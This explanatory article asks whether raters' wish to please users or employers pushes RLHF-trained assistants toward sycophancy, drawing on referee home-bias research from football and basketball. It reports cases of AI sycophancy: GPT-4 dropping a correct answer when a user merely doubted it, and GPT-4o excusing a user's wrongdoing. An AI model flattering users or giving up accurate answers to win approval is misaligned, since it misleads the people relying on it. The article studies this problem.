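# Audience Pressure on Human Feedback Raters and Sycophancy in AI Models

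## Who rates AI answers, and whom might they be trying to please?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A model trained only to predict text reproduces the patterns in its training text, including false and abusive ones, so developers train it further using human judgment. People compare the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

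The people who make the comparisons are called raters (or annotators or labelers in some research papers). Some are paid workers, and others are ordinary users who click on the reply they like. Either group may have someone to please. Audience pressure is a change in judgment caused by an audience's presence, power or known wishes rather than by the thing judged, as when a football referee favours the home side in front of a home crowd. If raters similarly favour answers that please the user or whoever pays them, that bias enters the training data and could be one reason why assistants flatter people and agree with their mistakes. Researchers have measured parts of this process in people who rate AI answers, but other parts are inferred from referees and from people in laboratory experiments.

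### From one comparison to a trained model

RLHF begins with a prompt, the text that a user types. The model writes two answers, a rater picks one, and the record of that pick is called a preference label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the steps that follow. If several people have judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the labels to train a reward model, a second program that takes any prompt and answer and returns a single number. Reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that earn higher numbers. The reward model stands in for human raters because people cannot read every answer the language model writes during training.

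*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, without human labels, and the reward model scored its answers. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point so that it would not drift toward odd answers that happened to score well.

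The link between labels and scores is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B has the score *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

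Training a reward model reverses this calculation. The developer starts with the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most likely, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap is about one point. If only 55 did, it is 0.2. A developer seldom has 100 opinions on one pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so they had to train their reward model on evidence pooled across many prompts.

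The formula doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing A. Choosing A to please somebody changes the scores by the same amount as choosing it on its merits, and a small, consistent bias in the labels can grow once the model is trained to produce whatever scores highest.

Some developers use methods, such as direct preference optimization, that train on the labels without a separate reward model. Coyne argues that nearly all the same questions about raters apply to these methods. Human approval is also only one part of the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like them.

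### When agreement is sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. For example, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which country was the largest producer of rice in 2020. It correctly answered China. They then expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure, without offering any argument or source. GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India.

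Other cases have no fact to look up. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human reply blamed the poster, saying that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, cleared the poster and praised the intention to clean up. The paper defines this behaviour as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others.

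Whether a model's agreement is sycophantic depends on whether the user is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates this with a subtraction problem. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that agrees is being sycophantic, but if the user believes the answer is 6, the same reply is correct. Counting how often a model agrees therefore does not measure sycophancy, which is why Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, judge whether each user's claim is valid before they grade the reply to it. Likewise, raters who prefer the agreeing answer when the user is right are doing their job well, so a preference for agreement is a warning sign only when the user is mistaken.

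*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not count politeness or appropriate empathy as sycophancy unless the support comes at the expense of honest judgment. *FIGS* (2026) criticises Cheng and colleagues' ELEPHANT test because one of its scorers flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. This objection doesn't apply to the park example, where the problem is the verdict rather than the tone. A reply can also flatter users while contradicting what they say. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who confesses to having done something wrong and a model that replies that the user did what was right for them.

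### The people a rater might want to please

The user is the most obvious person a rater might be trying to please. A rater who reads a heartfelt but mistaken message may prefer the gentler answer out of kindness, without sharing the mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer this as one reason why ratings might favour agreement. They also offer a rival explanation, which they call self-agreement, in which the rater holds the same false belief as the user and so thinks the agreeing answer is true. This rater is making an ordinary error, not trying to please anyone. Because both kinds of rater produce the same preference label, ratings that favour agreement are not enough to prove audience pressure.

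The employer or client has more power over a paid rater than any user does. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly by how often their trial ratings matched the researchers' own, wrote their instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting preferences depended on those instructions, on who gave them, and on the fact that this was a paid job.

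Whether such influence distorts ratings depends on whose judgment the rater is supposed to supply. Coyne distinguishes several possible roles. Raters may be asked to extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to decide, in which case their task is to guess what their employer would choose. They may instead be asked for independent evidence, such as whether an answer is true, which that kind of guessing would spoil. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, in which case deferring to the company would defeat the purpose of asking them. Developers seldom state which role they have in mind, so the same deference can be appropriate on one project and a source of bias on another.

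Fellow raters are also an audience, even if they never meet. Companies commonly check ratings against "gold" labels written by the designers or against other raters' choices. A worker who knows that agreement counts has a reason to pick the answer that others will probably pick. Coyne considers agreement checks reasonable when there is a real standard to converge on, but inappropriate when the aim is to record how the public's views differ. In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the disagreements could reflect both honest differences and errors.

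The last possible audience is the AI model itself. A rater who has just talked with an assistant for a while might feel awkward about giving it a low rating. This seems at first to be the least likely audience, because the model has no control over the rater's pay or reputation.

How much any of these audiences can influence a rater depends on how the task is set up. It matters whether a supervisor, a colleague or the user can tell who cast a vote. Raters' contracts, their instructions, the checks on their work and their contact with colleagues matter too. Little public information is available about these conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites documented psychological strain in content moderation and similar data work, but finds that direct evidence from preference ranking remains limited.

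Raters also differ in whether they wrote the prompt themselves. Labelling is called author-coupled if they did and independent if somebody else did. InstructGPT relied mostly on independent labelling by contractors, who tried to infer what OpenAI's customers had wanted. Chatbot Arena, a public site, collects votes from real users, who choose between two models' replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe something closer to role play in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if the requests were their own. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters are typically crowdworkers, but ChatGPT also shows some users two responses and asks which they prefer.

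These features do not always occur together. A user who votes at home on a reply to a private question has a large personal stake in the answer, but no colleague is watching. A contractor may have no stake in the question but depend heavily on the client's opinion.

### Referees as a hypothesis

Sport has decades of records on judges who are supposed to be neutral but work in front of partisan crowds. In their survey *Referee Bias*, Dohmen and Sauermann observe that a principal, such as a league, typically appoints referees to be impartial. In Coyne's terms, a referee's decisions are meant to be independent evidence, so any bias toward the crowd is a clear failure of the role.

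Dohmen (2005), in *Social Pressure Influences Decisions of Individuals*, examined twelve seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top football division. Referees added more injury time to close matches when the home team was behind, and they tended to favour the home team when awarding goals and penalties. This referee bias is one part of home advantage, which also includes anything that makes the players do better at home. Matches without spectators help to show how much of the bias depends on the crowd. Békés, Borza and Fleck argue in *Favoritism Under Multiple Sources of Social Pressure* that a referee may feel pressure from the host club as well as from its supporters. Similarly, a rater may have both a user and an employer in mind.

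The hypothesis is that raters favor an interested party for the same reasons that referees do. The comparison is valid only if four conditions are met.

For an audience to sway a judgment, the judge needs some discretion. A referee has it when estimating how much time to add, because no rule fixes the exact answer. Raters have as much freedom with some prompts, such as the one about rubbish in the park, but almost none with the subtraction. If audience pressure is at work, it should show more in advice than in arithmetic. Many raters may also lack a settled opinion to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. In their analysis of RLHF data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows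 that some labels depend on which raters are included, but not that an audience influences them.

Audience pressure also requires the judge to know what the audience wants, as everyone in a stadium knows what the home crowd wants. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), a psychology experiment, tested a model of how people behave when they must justify themselves to others. The model predicts that people who know their audience's views, and have not already committed themselves, will shift toward those views to save effort. People who don't know the views can't take this shortcut and may think more critically instead, so an audience with unknown wishes might even improve a rater's work. Users are a mixed case because someone who states a belief reveals what they think but may still want to hear if it is wrong.

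The judge must also learn of the wish. In a stadium, crowd noise conveys it. A rater can learn what a user wants from the prompt, either because the user says so or because the framing implies it. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. Raters learn what their employer wants from instructions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions had led InstructGPT to hedge too much on simple questions. They had told raters to reward humility about what is known, and they thought that raters had therefore rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

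Finally, the check on accuracy has to be weak, since a judge who expects errors to be exposed has a strong reason to get things right. When a program can test the answer, as with computer code or a formal proof, developers can base the reward on the test so that the rater's sympathies don't affect it. Preference labels mostly lack such a test. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that there is typically no "true label", because raters may legitimately differ, and that the finished model's performance is a late and noisy sign of how well any one rater worked.

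A referee's crowd is in the stadium and reacts at once, while a paid rater may never meet the user. InstructGPT's contractors saw only the text on the screen, not where a prompt or its answer would appear, and users had no way to jeer at a decision or find out who made it. For contractors, the client may therefore be a closer match to the home crowd than the user is. When users rate their own conversations, the judge and the interested party are the same person, so the ratings could favour agreement without pressure from anyone else.

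## Do referees favour the home side less in an empty stadium?

Almost every professional match has a crowd, so researchers cannot use ordinary matches to see how a referee would decide without one. The home team also has other advantages, such as knowing the ground and not having to travel. A closed-doors match removes the spectators but does not change the venue or the visitors' journey. If the reason for the closure has nothing to do with the referee, researchers can treat the match as part of a natural experiment, in which events rather than an experimenter determine which teams play in front of a crowd.

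Most of these studies count punishments. A referee who thinks a player has broken the rules calls a foul, which gives the other team the ball. The referee also shows a yellow card, a formal caution, for a worse offence. A second yellow card or a direct red card sends the player off and leaves the team one player short. Visiting teams normally collect more cards than home teams, and the studies test whether that gap shrinks without a crowd.

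### Italy in 2007

On 2 February 2007, supporters of the Italian clubs Catania and Palermo fought each other and the police in Catania. A police officer died and around a hundred people were injured. Until then, the government had let most clubs ignore a 2005 law on stadium safety. Afterwards, it made clubs with substandard stadiums play home matches without spectators.

*Behavior under Social Pressure* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks, 2007) lists 25 closed-doors matches in Italy's top two divisions that season. The researchers analysed 21 of them, leaving out Catania's four because the riot might have affected that club's results. They compared the 21 with matches played in front of crowds in the same season, about 580 matches in all.

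With spectators present, referees called 19.3 fouls per match against home teams and 19.4 against visitors. In the matches without spectators, they called 20.4 against home teams and 16.6 against visitors, a shift of about four fouls per match in the visitors' favour.

Adding up the two changes in this way removes anything that affects both teams equally. For example, players might tackle less fiercely in a silent stadium, which would reduce the cards on both sides. Yellow cards did fall for both teams when there were no spectators, from 2.45 to 1.95 per match for the home team and from 2.84 to 1.71 for the visitors. The visitors' drop was larger by 0.63 cards per match.

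Twenty-one matches is a small sample. Given the standard errors that Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks report, the true shift in fouls could be between two and six per match, and the shift in yellow cards between almost nothing and more than one. They also report a 70% effect for red cards, but their averages imply that referees showed only one red card in all 21 closed matches, so that figure is weak evidence.

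A change of referees does not explain the results. When Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks compared each referee's closed matches with the same referee's matches with crowds, the shift in fouls was slightly larger, at 4.4. These were experienced professionals who earned up to 70,000 euros a year plus a fee of up to 3,500 euros per match. Observers from the national referees' commission monitored their work, and poor performance could send them down to a lower league, but this checking was evidently not enough to remove the gap.

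### Other closures before the pandemic

*Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias* (Reade, Schreyer and Singleton, 2022) examines a larger set of early closures. It compares 160 closed-doors matches played between 2002 and the spring of 2020 in French, Italian and cross-border European competitions with more than 33,000 others. Football authorities had typically ordered the closures to punish clubs for violence, racist abuse or corruption. Over the whole period, visitors received 2.28 yellow cards per match and home teams 1.94, a gap of about a third of a card.

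Clubs aren't punished at random. A bitter rivalry may cause both trouble in the stands and extra fouls on the pitch, so a simple comparison of closed and open matches could mislead. Reade and colleagues therefore looked for other matches between the same two teams at the same ground, within two calendar years of each closure. They found 183 such matches, with at least one for 97 of the closed matches. They then adjusted for the strength of the teams and for the habits of each team and referee.

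Reade and colleagues found that visitors received about 20% fewer yellow cards without a crowd, and this estimate barely changed whichever adjustments they made. Home teams' cards did not change significantly, so any difference was small enough to be chance. The estimate for the gap between the two teams depended more on the adjustments. The gap narrowed by 0.46 of a card in the simple comparison, by 0.35 after adjusting for teams and referees, and by 0.23 after also adjusting for how ill-tempered each fixture usually was. They could not distinguish the last figure from zero.

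Unlike the Italian study, Reade and colleagues' study found no change in the number of fouls. In the 35 closed matches with suitable foul records, visitors received one fewer yellow card for every 22 fouls they committed, which suggests that referees were treating similar offences more leniently. However, a broader comparison with some 13,000 matches showed no difference in cards per foul. Reade and colleagues think such comparisons understate the effect because most of the open matches involve other teams or distant years. Even so, the cards-per-foul result depends more on the choice of comparison than the 20% fall in visitors' cards does.

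### The pandemic matches

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most professional football. When leagues resumed in May and June, most kept spectators out, so researchers could compare matches before and after the crowds disappeared, in the same season and with the same teams and largely the same referees.

In *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions*, Bryson, Dolton and colleagues (2021) compared matches with and without crowds, using 6,481 matches from 23 leagues in 17 countries, 1,498 of them behind closed doors. After adjusting for the teams, the referee and ordinary variation in attendance, they found that without a crowd visitors received 0.22 fewer yellow cards per match and home teams about 0.10 more, which narrowed the gap by 0.32 of a card. This is close to the middle estimate from the earlier closures, although those happened for quite different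 reasons.

Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues (2021), in *How does spectator presence affect football?*, studied about 37,000 professional matches with spectators and 1,006 without, from ten leagues in six countries, plus 5,624 German amateur matches, which hardly anyone attends even in normal times. In the 2019/20 season, when spectators were present, referees called 0.48 fewer fouls and showed 0.33 fewer yellow cards per match against home teams than against visitors. In empty stadiums, they called 0.26 more fouls and showed 0.15 more yellow cards against home teams than against visitors. The usual favour to the home team disappeared, and for yellow cards it slightly reversed.

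Home advantage as a whole fell much less. The home team's average lead in goals went from 0.27 to 0.23 in the same season, which could easily be chance. Using ten seasons of data, Wunderlich and colleagues estimated a drop of about a third, just short of statistical significance. Teams in the amateur leagues had about as much home advantage as professional teams did in empty stadiums. Much of home advantage must therefore come from something other than a large crowd, even if referee bias comes from the crowd.

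During the pandemic, as well as closing stadiums to fans, leagues allowed extra substitutions and squeezed matches into a shorter period. Players had missed weeks of training and may have avoided close contact. Most of these changes affected both teams, so comparing home with away removes part of their effect, but tiredness could still have affected the travelling team more. The earlier closures avoided these complications, but they were few and often followed bad behaviour by fans. Both sets of matches point to a similar reduction in the yellow-card gap, which is reassuring because their weaknesses differ.

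*The cauldron has cooled down* (Leitner, Daumann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 26 studies of football during the pandemic. Ten concluded that home advantage fell strongly without spectators, eight that it fell, two that it fell slightly and six that it did not change.

This count is less decisive than it looks because many of the 26 studies analysed the same matches, and a large share of them include the German top division. Leitner and colleagues also scored each study by its stated conclusion, although the studies drew conclusions about different outcomes. They list Bryson and colleagues under "strongly reduced home advantage" because of its yellow-card result, but that study found no significant effect on scores or home wins. Wunderlich and colleagues appear under "no change", even though their study found that the bias in fouls and cards disappeared completely. The review is therefore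 better evidence about home advantage in general than about referees. Referee bias was named as an explanation for the findings in 14 of the 26 studies.

### Separating the referee from the players

A visiting team's yellow cards depend on how many offences its players commit and on how readily the referee punishes them. A crowd can affect both. If home players attack more when their supporters are cheering, the visitors spend more time defending, and defenders under pressure commit more fouls. Even a fair referee would then show them more cards. If the home team attacks less in an empty stadium, the visitors will get fewer cards even if the referee judges fouls the same way.

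Home teams attacked less without spectators. Bilalić, Gula and Vaci (2021), in *Home advantage mediated (HAM) by referee bias and team performance during covid*, compared 3,225 matches with spectators and 1,131 without, from 12 European leagues in the 2019/20 season. Without fans, home teams took 1.3 fewer shots and won 0.7 fewer corners per match, while the visitors' figures hardly changed. *Asymmetric effects of spectator presence on home and away team performance* reports a similar pattern from South Korea, based on matches with and without spectators within the 2021 season. Home teams took more shots when spectators were present, but their results were no better.

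The crowd's effect on players could also hide referee bias. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks argue that home players are likely to play more intensely in front of their own supporters. If this makes them commit more real fouls, a fair referee would punish home teams more when the stadium is full, and the simple comparison would understate any bias in their favour. It would exaggerate the bias if the crowd mainly made the home team more dominant rather than more aggressive.

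We can't tell from a count of decisions why referees made them, just as we can't tell from preference labels why raters preferred one response to another. Football researchers have tried several ways to address this problem.

The Italian study found no significant shift between home and away teams in the players' shots on or off target, tackles, tackle success rate, passing accuracy or possession. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks took this as strong evidence that the referees had changed rather than the players.

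With only 21 closed matches, though, the test could easily have missed a real change. The home team's lead in shots on target shrank by 0.44 per match in the Italian data, which was not statistically significant. Wunderlich and colleagues later found a reduction of 0.41 in a much larger sample, which was clearly significant, so the Italian players may well have changed their behaviour by the usual amount. The evidence on tackles, passing and possession was weaker still, because it covered only the top division, which had seven of the closed matches.

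Bryson and colleagues similarly reasoned that the players' behaviour had probably not changed, because scores had not changed significantly. But football scores are low and depend heavily on luck, so they are a poor guide to how a match was played. Their data did not include fouls for every league, but they cite Endrich and Gesche, who found that in Germany, fouls against the home team rose by about one per match relative to the visitors when there was no crowd. There was generally about one yellow card for every ten fouls, so the extra foul accounts for only a small part of the half-card shift that both groups of researchers found in Germany.

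Reade and colleagues divided cards by fouls, which seems to get closer to the referee's judgment. If the visitors commit the same number of fouls and receive fewer cards, the referee appears to have become more lenient. But the referee also decides what counts as a foul. A referee who favours the home team may call more fouls against the visitors as well as booking them more often, and dividing cards by fouls would then hide part of the bias. The totals also don't show how bad each foul was.

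In *No Fans–No Pressure*, Leitner and Richlan (2021) looked at the reasons for yellow cards in 1,286 matches. Without fans, referees booked home players more often for fouls, regardless of the course of the game. Bookings for complaining or unsporting behaviour changed by similar amounts for home and away teams. The shift was therefore concentrated in judgments about physical contact, which could mean that referees assessed tackles differently or that players tackled differently.

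In *Home advantage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, McCarrick, Bilalić and colleagues (2021) made the most direct attempt to remove the players' influence. They analysed 4,844 matches from 15 leagues in 11 countries and adjusted for each team's attacking dominance. In effect, they checked whether the crowd still made a difference to the referee when teams had attacked about equally. The bias was smaller after this adjustment but remained statistically significant for fouls and yellow cards. They found no effect for red cards.

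The University of Leeds, where McCarrick worked, put more emphasis on the reduction. In its *How empty stadiums affected football during pandemic*, McCarrick says that the fans' influence on referees "mostly disappears" once the style of play is taken into account. If so, most of the apparent referee bias comes from the home team's attacking.

Bilalić and colleagues got a different result, although Bilalić worked on both studies and both cover the same season. They combined fouls, yellow cards and red cards into a punishment score, and corners, shots and shots on target into a dominance score. They then estimated how much of the effect of playing at home on punishment came through dominance. With fans present, playing at home lowered a team's punishment score by 0.42 units, and dominance accounted for 0.12 of that. Without fans, playing at home raised the score by 0.16.

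The total effect of playing at home changed by 0.58 units when the fans left. The part that dominance could not explain went from −0.30 to +0.19, a change of 0.49. By this calculation, about five-sixths of the change in refereeing remained after adjusting for dominance. Across the studies, some of the change in fouls and yellow cards remains after adjustment, but estimates of how much vary widely.

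Adjusting for dominance may also remove some of the referee bias it is meant to isolate. If referees let home players tackle hard when the crowd supports them, the home team will win the ball more often and take more shots, so part of its dominance will result from the referee's leniency. Bilalić and colleagues tested a version of their model in which refereeing affects performance, and the referees still played an important part in the change. They acknowledge that totals for a match or a season can't show which came first. On the other hand, shots and corners do not measure reckless tackling, so some real change in the players' behaviour may remain after the adjustment and look like referee bias.

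The football studies lack an independent judgment of each incident. Wunderlich and colleagues say their data could reflect the players' fouling as well as the referees' bias, because nobody had objectively evaluated the incidents that referees penalised. They still consider bias the most plausible explanation, partly because experiments have shown that crowd noise can affect how referees judge a tackle.

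### Mixed results and the return of crowds

The averages combine countries with very different results. Tilp and Thaller (2020), in *Covid-19 Has Turned Home Advantage Into Home Disadvantage*, found that teams in Germany's Bundesliga won 54% of all points at home before the interruption and 44% in the 83 matches without an audience. Hill and Van Yperen (2021), in *Losing the Home Field Advantage When Playing Behind Closed Doors During COVID-19*, also found a substantial drop in home points in Germany, but not in the three other countries they studied. Yellow cards moved against the home team in all of them except England. Refereeing and results therefore don't have to change together.

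Some researchers found little sign that referees had changed. According to Leitner and colleagues, Fischer and Haucap studied the top three German divisions and found a reduced home advantage only in the first. Fischer and Haucap had no strong evidence that refereeing was responsible and preferred a psychological explanation based on how full the stadiums usually were. Bryson and colleagues found that empty stadiums made no significant difference to the yellow-card gap in the six countries in their sample where small crowds returned after the shutdown. Crowds in those countries are normally small, so referees there may have been under less pressure to begin with. The estimate was also so imprecise that it was compatible with a shift of a third of a card in the usual direction.

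The first period of closed matches lasted only a few weeks and had unbalanced fixture lists, and the surprise of playing in silence might explain some of what happened. The 2020/21 season offers a longer and more balanced test, since most of it took place without spectators and each team met the others both at home and away. *A complete season with attendance restrictions confirms the relevant contribution of spectators* covers almost 4,000 matches from that season in the first and second divisions of five leading European countries. Home advantage was smaller than in earlier seasons but still present, and referees showed no bias towards the home team.

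Schank, Voigt and Orthey (2024), in *During and after COVID-19*, followed the Bundesliga from 2016 to 2024. In the last nine rounds of 2019/20, the first without spectators, the home team's chance of winning fell by 13 percentage points. In 2020/21 home advantage was almost back to its level before the pandemic, although most matches still had no spectators. Schank and colleagues suggest that teams had become used to empty stadiums, but they also mention that the first drop may have been a general effect of lockdown and had little to do with crowds. Their study measures goals and wins, so it does not show whether German referees went back to favouring home teams.

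In England's top four divisions, by contrast, *No Crowds, No Home Advantage in Football during the COVID-19 Season* found no home advantage in 2020/21. Teams in different countries evidently adapted to empty stadiums differently.

If crowds cause referee bias, the bias should return when they do. The evidence is thin because most studies of the return measured match results rather than referees' decisions. In Brazil, *Two Years of COVID-19 Pandemic* found that home advantage rose during the 2021 season once stadiums admitted part of the usual crowd. In the Bundesliga, home advantage was at its normal level in the two seasons after the restrictions ended. Both findings are consistent with a crowd effect, but the German recovery began while stadiums were still mostly empty, and neither finding separates referee bias from other causes of home advantage. A study that tracked cards and fouls during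 the closure and after crowds returned, adjusted for style of play, would be a stronger test.

### Basketball

Unlike football, professional basketball in North America has a public record of referees' mistakes. Since 2015 the National Basketball Association (NBA) has published reports on the last two minutes of close games. League officials mark each call as correct or incorrect and list the violations referees missed. Correct calls against the visitors therefore do not count as bias, even if the visitors commit more fouls because they are under pressure.

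Pelechrinis (2022), in *Implicit Biases in Refereeing*, used these reports to count the mistakes that helped the home team and subtract those that hurt it, then simulated the result expected if mistakes fell on the two teams by chance. The simulation accounted for the type of violation, since referees miss some types far more often than others. From 2015 to 2019, home teams benefited from about 142 more mistakes than chance would predict, or 28 per season. From 2020 to 2022, the excess was about nine, or three per season, well within the range of chance.

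This supports the football findings with a better measure of accuracy, but spectators were present for much of the period in which the bias was missing. The 2020 season began with normal crowds and ended at a single site without fans. The following season started in mostly empty arenas, and crowds came back gradually. In the 2020 season, the league had also begun letting coaches challenge one call per game by video review. Pelechrinis notes that the drop could have come from the empty arenas or be part of a longer trend. The reports also cover only the final minutes of close games, so they don't measure bias in the rest of the game.

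Results in basketball changed as well. Leitner and colleagues cite an NBA study by Leota and others in which home teams won 58.7% of games with crowds and 50.6% without. *The Influence of Home-Court Advantage in Elite Basketball* describes work by De Angelis and Reade on ten European leagues. The home team's probability of winning was 5.1% lower in games without spectators, but it stayed lower after the spectators returned. It rose in Greece and Lithuania. The absence of a crowd alone does not easily explain why the drop persisted.

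According to the same review by Leitner and colleagues, ice hockey referees penalised visitors more than home teams when crowds were present and both about equally when crowds were absent. In baseball, the absence of spectators hardly changed home advantage.

### How many decisions change

The table shows how the balance of decisions between home and away teams changed when the crowd was absent. A figure of 0.5 means the balance moved by half a decision per match in the visitors' favour.

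| Study | Closed matches | Fouls | Yellow cards | Red cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks | 21 | 3.96 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Reade and colleagues | 97 | no significant change | 0.23 to 0.46 | not estimated |
| Bryson and colleagues | 1,498 | not measured | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 1,006 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Bilalić and colleagues | 1,131 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

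The Italian figure for fouls is about five times as large as the figures from the pandemic. It comes from only 21 matches, and chance can produce a very large estimate in a sample that small, so the later studies are a better guide to the usual size of the effect. None of the figures in the table is adjusted for how much each team attacked, so the part of the effect due to referees may be smaller.

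In the pandemic studies, the shift in yellow cards was between 0.3 and 0.5 per match, or one card every two or three matches. A Bundesliga team plays 17 home matches in a season, so the shift relative to its visitors would add up to between five and eight cards. The shift in fouls was slightly less than one per match, and a typical Bundesliga match has about 24. The shift in red cards was about one every 25 to 35 matches.

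Changes this small rarely decide who wins. Bilalić and colleagues attribute almost a fifth of the fall in home advantage to refereeing and most of the rest to the home team's weaker play.

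## Do larger crowds sway referees more, and why?

Studies of closed-doors matches compare a crowd with no crowd. If crowds cause referee bias, then larger, closer and more one-sided crowds should cause more of it. The effect of crowd size is harder to study than the effect of a closure because attendance isn't random. Clubs with big crowds also tend to have better players, more money and more influence, any of which might affect a referee.

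Several researchers have used stoppage time to measure referee bias, which avoids some of the problems with counting fouls and cards. After 90 minutes, the referee adds time for injuries, substitutions and other delays. The added time mostly helps the losing team, since it needs a goal. A referee who favours the home team will therefore add more time when that team is one goal behind than when it is one goal ahead. Players can still affect the total by wasting time, but researchers can measure most of the delays and adjust for them.

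### Stoppage time in Spain and Germany

In *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005) studied two seasons of Spanish football from the 1990s. Referees lengthened close matches when the home team was behind and shortened them when it was ahead, a difference of 113 seconds. They showed no such bias in matches that were not close, where a little more time was unlikely to matter.

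Garicano and colleagues then looked for signs that the crowd was responsible. The bias was greater when attendance was higher, but smaller when the crowd filled more of the stadium. A fuller stadium usually contains a larger share of visiting supporters, so the crowd is less one-sided. They concluded that referees wanted to satisfy the crowd. They also found that the bias grew after wins began to earn three points instead of two, which gave the home supporters more to gain.

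Dohmen repeated the test with German data and found a much smaller bias. Among 1,166 matches with a one-goal difference after 90 minutes, referees added about 21 seconds more when the home team was behind. Adjusting for injuries, substitutions, cards and the strength of the teams hardly changed this figure. At half-time, when the losing team still had 45 minutes to score, the difference was only about seven seconds. Unlike the Spanish referees, the German referees did not add less time when the home team was ahead than when the match was tied.

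Two of the Spanish signs of crowd influence were also missing in Germany, where neither the number of spectators nor the share of seats filled had a significant effect on the bias. The result for the three-point rule depended on which seasons Dohmen compared. The bias shrank between the last season with two points for a win and the first with three, the opposite of what happened in Spain, but other pairs of seasons gave the Spanish result. Garicano and colleagues had only two seasons to compare, so their finding about the rule could easily reflect ordinary year-to-year variation.

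### The same test in empty stadiums

Békés and colleagues had far more data, with 18,118 matches from the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2011 and 2021. In 6,667 of these, one goal separated the teams after 90 minutes. They recorded the time of every pass, foul and substitution, so they could estimate how long the ball had been out of play. They also adjusted for how far forward the losing team was playing, because referees often let an attack finish before blowing the final whistle.

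Referees added 13 seconds more stoppage time when the home team was behind, on top of an average of just over four minutes. Dohmen reports that the two teams together score about 0.05 goals per minute of stoppage time, so the extra 13 seconds produce about one more goal in every 90 such matches.

Pandemic matches without spectators let Békés and colleagues test whether the crowd caused referees' bias in added time, since the host clubs stayed the same. The bias fell by only one second, though it should have disappeared if referees were adding time to please spectators. Békés and colleagues conclude that the crowd was not the cause.

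The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The standard error on the one-second change is about five seconds, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 11 seconds to a rise of nine. The bias in empty stadiums could have been anywhere from three to 23 seconds. The best estimate is almost no change, but a substantial crowd effect remains possible.

The evidence about the host club is more precise. The bias was 23 seconds when one of the top six teams in a league was at home and 11 seconds for other hosts. It was about 30 seconds when the top team hosted the bottom one and roughly zero when the bottom team hosted the top one. Measuring a club's influence by its income, the value of its players or its past results gave similar results.

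Békés and colleagues suggest several ways a club might influence a referee. Its staff look after the referee on match day and sometimes give gifts. Famous players and managers confront the referee about decisions they dislike, and a mistake that hurts a top club attracts far more media coverage than one that hurts a small club. The researchers also looked for a career motive, since refereeing in European competitions is prestigious and the top clubs play in them, but referees who showed more bias were no more likely to get those appointments.

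League position is only an indirect measure of these pressures and doesn't show whether hospitality, star players or the fear of bad press is at work. The figure of zero for the weakest hosts against the strongest visitors also suggests that referees may defer to powerful clubs both at home and away. Millions of people still watched on television when stadiums were closed, and top clubs have more of these viewers, so some of the apparent influence of a club could come from its television audience.

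### Why the Spanish and five-league studies disagree

The two studies agree that referees give the losing home team more time. They disagree about how much and why.

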